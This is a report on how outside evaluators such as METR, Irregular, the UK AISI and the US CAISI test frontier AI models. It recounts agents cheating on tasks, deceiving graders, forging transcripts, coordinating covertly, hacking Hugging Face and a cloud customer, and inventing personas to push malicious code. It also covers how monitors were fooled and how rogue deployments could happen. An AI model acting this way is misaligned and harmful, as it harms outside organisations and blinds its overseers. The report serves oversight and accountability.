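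Anthropic changed its mind after studying the incidents for longer. It found that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to cause harm to finish the exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, its tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic discovered the tendency by accident, through a test of what its models could do. A properly sealed network would have protected the victims, but Anthropic might then have learned about the problem much later.

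### What a contractor tells the public

Developers choose and pay Irregular, and there is experimental evidence from India that payment by the client can bias an auditor's findings. There is no sign that payment contributed to the open connection. But afterwards Irregular was in the awkward position of deciding how much to reveal about incidents involving its own customers.

In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular later said it had already told Google about the problem by then. It published its findings on 14 August and said it had timed publication to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until five weeks later.

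The findings mainly covered the scenario with the matching name. Woodward criticised Irregular for giving no dates, naming nobody responsible for the fixes and offering no way for outsiders to check that they worked. Irregular didn't answer The Record's questions about the findings. The AI Security Institute had been more open about its own incident earlier that month, publishing the number of events, when it detected them and which models were involved. Irregular may have had to keep some of its customers' information private, but the public would have learned a good deal from a total without names.

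SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out a gap in the contracts developers use to buy this work, which usually cover a single engagement. If the evaluator discovers a fault months later, the customer needs to know whether its own tests ran on the faulty setup, so the evaluator has to record the configuration it uses each time. A contractual right to that information would have been useful to all four developers here, though it would not have helped the organisations whose systems their models entered.

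Those organisations have somewhat more to gain from voluntary guidance that the American government issued in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) applies to evaluators as well as developers. It recommends that after an incident they coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

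### Delays and stricter conditions

Anthropic restarted its own hacking evaluations after a brief pause, but outside evaluators had to wait longer. By 31 August, they could again test the hacking abilities of unreleased Claude models if they accepted new conditions, so their halt lasted at most five and a half weeks. If Anthropic had wanted to release a new model during that time, it would have had to delay the release, use older results or rely on its own staff.

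Under the new conditions, tests run without internet access by default, and the evaluator has to verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator should also have the model try to escape the test environment under close supervision, and make sure that the exercise can be solved. Instructions must state which systems the model may attack. During the test, a monitor has to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes out of bounds.

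These precautions are sensible, but they take time. Anthropic would ideally like evaluators to spend a long time on the escape tests before they start the evaluation itself. That will be difficult for a firm that usually has two or three days for the whole job. Evaluators can do some of the work in advance and reuse it, but developers will probably have to give them more notice or accept fewer tests.

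Irregular at first responded more drastically, cutting off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them, according to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Irregular has argued that some tests need a controlled connection, because real attackers use the internet. A model that can't look anything up or download a tool may do worse in the test than it would if a criminal were using it. Anthropic now allows for exceptions, provided that it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run in which the model strays outside its task.

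## A nonprofit evaluator: METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It doesn't charge developers, whereas Irregular depends on fees from those whose models it tests. METR used to concentrate on what agents could do. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and stop them.

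Answering the newer questions requires more access, including information about how a company monitors its agents. Developers gave METR much more of this information in 2025 and 2026, although they still decided how much to share.

### Testing through an API

METR's first tests of unreleased models were informal pilots. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave it some non-public access and free computing credits, but did not formally commit to continuing, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

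METR usually worked through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI described the terms of outside testing for its 2025 model o3 in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. METR measured how well o3 could work on its own and how often it exploited flaws in a task's scoring. OpenAI gave its outside testers early checkpoints and the final release candidates, and some testers could use a helpful-only version. The longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. OpenAI limited the number of requests testers could send, but allowed them more than ordinary customers. Testers could repeat their tests on the released model and publish those results without OpenAI's approval.

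OpenAI was fairly generous by the standards of the time. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous abilities before releasing its model. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported giving evaluators more than three weeks but wouldn't name them. Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who offered more did so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. They also found that these developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

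### Reading Anthropic's risk reports

By then METR had tried something different with Anthropic. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successor's training data. Anthropic's reasons were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

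METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the organisation checked this argument between 20 August and 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, an internal critique by its own staff, and samples of its test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to stop writing such reasoning down without changing its behaviour.

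Anthropic initially answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The exchange is good evidence that outside review can be useful even when the developer's staff know far more about the model. Testing through an API probably would not have revealed the mistake, because it concerned how Anthropic had trained the model.

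METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of the reasons. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning by "instinct", without writing it down, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR still considered it unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

METR also compared the full report with the public version. Anthropic had marked each cut, and the cuts covered details of how it filtered training data, trained its models and changed them between generations. METR judged that the missing details could plausibly help competitors and that publishing them would do little for safety. Readers can't check this judgement, but they now have an outside evaluator's view of the cuts as well as Anthropic's.

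The review was less suited to catching deliberate deception. Anthropic let METR test the honesty of the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used for Opus 4 exceeded that used for earlier models.

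In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic revised the report after the first. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR based its agreement partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

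### The Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning, and see non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. METR says the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

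METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

To study the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's systems. Agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did significantly worse when they needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent might do.

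To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, companies' private disclosures and its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depends on whether a company would catch such an attempt. The companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, much as they can cover a model's written reasoning. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current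 models to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher had.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes this work for its supporters, concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

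The finding about monitors is reassuring only if a model's written reasoning is honest. METR had some technical evidence for this, including details of the models' architecture showing that they couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. But it also relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's 2025 correction shows that a company can be wrong about its own training even when it is cooperating.

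METR thinks periodic assessments of a company are a more promising way to study misalignment than a separate assessment of each public release. They cover models the company uses only internally, and they give evaluators more time because no launch date is approaching. However, a dangerous model could appear between assessments.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

METR still tests individual models before release, and its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how difficult that has become. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a version without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

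METR tried to measure Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model succeeds on half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) published three estimates, each using a different method of scoring such attempts.

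| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard method may underestimate Sol, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating as success may overestimate it. Leaving the cheating out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. An estimate of 71 hours is also far beyond the longest tasks in the set. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

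METR nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement provided little evidence for it.

Tasks with fewer loopholes would help measure ability, but they wouldn't settle whether models are learning to hide bad behaviour. METR took some comfort in Sol having misbehaved openly and in OpenAI having detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR warned that a better-behaved future model could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

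METR published the evaluation on 26 June, the same day that agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to an internal software store. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The company began a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. In hindsight, METR's reassurance about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour looks too strong.

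### How the agents attacked Hugging Face

The store was Artifactory, a program from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages agents had left there. The next day, OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments. It then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. In each task, an agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

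The benchmark's designers say that about 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes much of what followed to agents that were given impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat.

OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they shared one copy of Artifactory, which didn't separate its users' activity. Late on 8 July, an agent that couldn't solve its task discovered it could create folders there, and used a folder's name to ask the others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

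The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could then calculate the answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated grader would inspect the record of each run, called a transcript, and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to deceive this grader, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't have one and would have accepted the flags they had calculated.

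One agent with a large remaining budget assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter their own transcripts or tamper with the grading. Agents sometimes ran experiments for the group even though doing so ruined their own chances of finishing a task. On 9 July they also took control of a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet.

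The agents targeted Hugging Face because it hosted records of AI agents attempting similar tasks, which might contain clues about the grader. On 10 July, one of the attacking agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated files. By that afternoon, another agent could run commands on the company's servers, and the group began moving through its systems. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they reached several private database records and private collections of code.

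A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the group's research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one refused and called the activity malicious. This fits METR's finding in May that agents break rules to complete hard tasks, although few people would have expected hundreds to do it together.

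### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, because their drafts had revealed gaps in the data.

A report based only on the original two days would have drawn on far fewer transcripts and misunderstood one of the central agents in the attack. The team started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit, it had about 1,300, chosen mainly by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. During the third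 visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually the one that had assigned so many of the jobs.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Three people couldn't read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

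METR found no instance of its analysts lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". METR had already pointed out that nobody could have covered so much material in the time available without AI, which is true but is also a reason to allow more time.

To test how complete its records were, the team took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had sent them. It estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The broad sequence of events also matches the timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI produced. Claims about why the agents acted as they did are less certain, because they depend on written reasoning that other AI agents selected and summarised.

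The transcripts may not be entirely accurate. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. All the substitutions METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

OpenAI set the period the team could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models were involved, what they did and why, and whether they concealed it. They did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The agents also broke further into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, outside the period under investigation. The team couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked researchers' access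 to it after the attack.

METR had called for a much broader inquiry the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted independent researchers to examine the causes as well as the events, and acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The narrower inquiry was quicker, and METR published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. It gave the public a detailed account of what the agents had done, but little basis for judging whether OpenAI had made a repeat less likely.

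### Who pays METR

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, or donations made at their direction. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and METR earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

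METR's first large grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at the conference organisation TED. The project raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and that it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because commitments may cover several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

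METR does accept free use of the companies' models. During the six days at OpenAI, it used about $400,000 worth, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cost of an entire audit lasting several weeks. The use probably cost OpenAI less than the list price, but METR would have had to raise a lot of money to do the same work as a paying customer. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, adds in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several companies have also given it free access for research unconnected with any particular evaluation.

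### Whether METR can afford to offend

METR still needs the companies to give it access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that even an unpaid evaluator must consider whether it will lose future work if it publishes a critical report. Losing access would be nearly as serious for METR as losing income would be for Irregular.

The contracts also give companies some leverage. Under the non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of OpenAI's review. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

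The terms of the Hugging Face investigation were similar, but the editing went further. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. METR stated that the report disclosed any other removals important to its conclusions. METR also changed emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

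METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said these concerns had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

The reply is reasonable up to a point. METR published plenty that was embarrassing to OpenAI and had earlier called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. An organisation that cared only about access would probably have done neither. Wanting to encourage other companies to allow investigations is also more than self-interest, because the public can learn from those investigations too. But readers now know that METR considered a company's feelings when deciding how to present its findings, and they can't compare the drafts to see what difference this made.

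METR has also not yet had to tell the public that a company's new model is too dangerous to release. Doing so would make it much harder to keep a good relationship with the company than criticising its reasoning does. In its reviews of Anthropic's reports and its evaluation of Sol, METR criticised the developer's evidence or the model's behaviour but agreed that the risk was low enough, or the ability limited enough, for the developer's main conclusion to stand. The Hugging Face investigation excluded any verdict on OpenAI's safeguards.

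A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and suggested following the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. The commenter argued that if companies wouldn't voluntarily grant that level of access and editorial independence, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 are still voluntary.

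## Government institutes: the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI

Britain and the United States each run an institute that tests advanced AI models. Both are publicly funded, so they don't rely on fees from developers, as Irregular does, or on donations, as METR does. However, they need developers' consent because neither can legally demand access to a model.

### Budgets and staff

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about new risks, and offers more than £15 million in research grants. The institute also takes part in joint exercises with its counterparts in other countries.

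AISI can do some of its work without anyone's permission. For example, it compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two of the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No single developer has an obvious reason to pay for that comparison, but a government needs it to judge how soon an ability that one company restricts will be available to everyone.

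DSIT allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to spend £60 million a year on it from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If spread over the four years of the existing plan, that would raise the annual budget by half. Before the increase, Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, described AISI as the best-funded agency of its kind in the world.

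The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as AISI, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If Brundage and colleagues' cost estimate is right, CAISI could afford continuous technical checks at two or three developers, with little left for anything else.

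CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. Other staff have left too. This turnover is unlikely to help CAISI recruit specialists.

### CAISI's agreements up to late 2026

CAISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

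Under these agreements CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified environments, and evaluators from elsewhere in the government can take part. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That count is hard to interpret, since an evaluation could be anything from an afternoon of benchmarking to months of attacks on a product.

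On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use or when companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't tell whether the framework gives CAISI anything that the existing agreements don't.

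In the autumn the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). More importantly, the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it no longer published reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

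Some of the centre's other work still reaches the public. It helped to write the government's October guidance on incidents during training and evaluation, drawing on its own experience of running secure tests. The same month its partner Scale AI, a private company, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still usually answered it. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and preventing such training is a good reason for a government to have its own tests. But the public can't learn from guidance and benchmarks what CAISI found when it tested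 a particular company's unreleased model.

### Testing with inside access

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), by the developer OpenAI, gives the fullest public account of what the institutes do with their access. From May 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards for many different requests.

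OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, helpful-only models, and its internal guidance on what counts as misuse. AISI could read the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger. It could also have individual protections switched off to see how well the rest worked. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until after ChatGPT Agent came out in July and GPT-5 in August.

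AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI repaired its software, changed how it enforced its rules, and further trained some of its classifiers (the filters that detect dangerous content). Some of the faults let harmful material in or out without setting off the moderation system. These came from how OpenAI had put the product together rather than from how the model answered, so testing only the model would have missed them.

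By OpenAI's account, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of alerts. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker, whom it would eventually ban. AISI's work supports the claim about flagging, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would ban an attacker in time, because OpenAI had turned off its banning system so that AISI could work without interruption.

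CAISI's best-documented success also concerns ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later tested the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws, which at first looked harmless because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken over the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

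The repair was very quick, and finding the flaws took knowledge of both ordinary software security and AI. But CAISI was testing a product that customers could already use, so the case is better evidence for continuing to test after release than for testing beforehand.

AISI measures hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one range in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI repeated the test within about a month, and in May a newer checkpoint completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement could easily be chance. The three completions in April are more informative, because they show that the model could sometimes carry out a full attack on this network.

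In September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI published the results of tests it had run before the release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In these tests, Astra departed from safety rules more often than two earlier OpenAI models. With the classifiers off, AISI could see how the model itself tends to behave, which matters if someone gets past the filters or if OpenAI's own staff use the model without them. Ordinary customers would have used a more restricted version. OpenAI may have had the findings earlier, but customers who adopted Astra in those 25 days did so without them.

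### AISI's own incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI evaluation took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs, nearly all by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
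|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong, but the runs were not independent, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the model's normal rate of misbehaviour. One agent was responsible for most of the activity. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and it left accounts and material that later agents found and used. One bad run may therefore have made others more likely.

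In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also messaged real people to try to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. In several cases, though, AISI thought the attempt had come close to succeeding and that only human vigilance had stopped it.

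Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. AISI was less sure what the agent believed. The records were mixed on when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and whether it thought the people were part of the exercise.

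AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. The access let them download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. This resembles the impossible tasks that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

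AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. That compares well with Irregular, whose customers' models had been reaching real companies for months before anyone noticed. But AISI was fortunate that the agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off a general alarm. Nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself, and a less conspicuous agent might have carried on for longer.

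Since then AISI has required staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. It is giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. It is also adding monitoring that can block an out-of-bounds action as it happens. Staff will check that a model can solve each task in the intended way. AISI is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

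It also planned an outside review by METR. METR has the right expertise, having investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it receives support from AISI. If the review goes ahead, METR will be examining one of its backers, much as a paid contractor evaluates its client.

AISI admitted that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. This is worrying because the institute's main job is to know how capable models have become. AISI had known since April that a Mythos model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

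### Whether governments should do the testing

The main attraction of a public evaluator is that its income doesn't depend on the companies it tests, so AISI can publish an unflattering result about Astra without losing money. But governments have their own interests. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact with the American government, and NIST expects the testing agreements to help officials follow international competition in AI. CAISI may therefore hesitate to embarrass a leading American company. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has also urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, though its motives may be entirely public-spirited.

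Governments can also draw on knowledge that private evaluators lack. To judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon, an evaluator may need to compare its answers with secret information. CAISI can do this in classified settings, with advice from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government. OpenAI cites access to national security expertise as one of its reasons for working with both institutes. However, the public can't check a conclusion that rests on classified evidence.

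Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while CAISI publishes no results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thinks the administration's focus on national security is pushing aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His comments appear in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which carries the Associated Press report in full.

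Public institutes may also struggle to keep up. AISI, which has far more money than CAISI, was slow to reconsider internet access. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A test that checks only the final booking could miss a serious earlier mistake. To catch it, someone has to read or reliably summarise every step, which takes far more work than marking answers.

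The lack of legal power seems the most serious weakness, because more money wouldn't fix it. A developer that expects a bad result can refuse access or offer it too late to be useful. The institute can then complain publicly, but that would risk its access to the next model, a problem METR also faces. OpenAI cooperated in 2025 far more than a reluctant company would, so its example is a poor guide to how the arrangement would work with one. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asks what role government testing has left if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders.

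*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes from other industries to propose a division of labour. Public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access, because the information is sensitive and mistakes could have very serious consequences. Private auditors under public oversight could handle black-box tests and reviews of companies' governance and security. AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards fits the public role well. But the paper also suggests that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of public staff. If CAISI employed 200 people, its budget would come to $50,000 per person, with nothing left for computing.

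Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a larger share of the work, along with deep access to models and company records. They want a range of nonprofit and commercial auditors, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments having enough experts and moving fast enough. To stop the auditors from becoming lenient, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit American listed companies.

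This plan would put less strain on the public payroll, and specialists who would never take a government salary could still do the work. The supervisor would still need experts of its own. Without people who can tell a good test of a model from a poor one, it would have to judge auditors by their paperwork, and those people are scarce and everyone else wants to hire them. The supervisor would also need protection from politics. If the government could dismiss its head within days, as it did at CAISI, auditors and developers would soon learn that they had to satisfy the government of the day rather than the supervisor.

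## Developers testing each other: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

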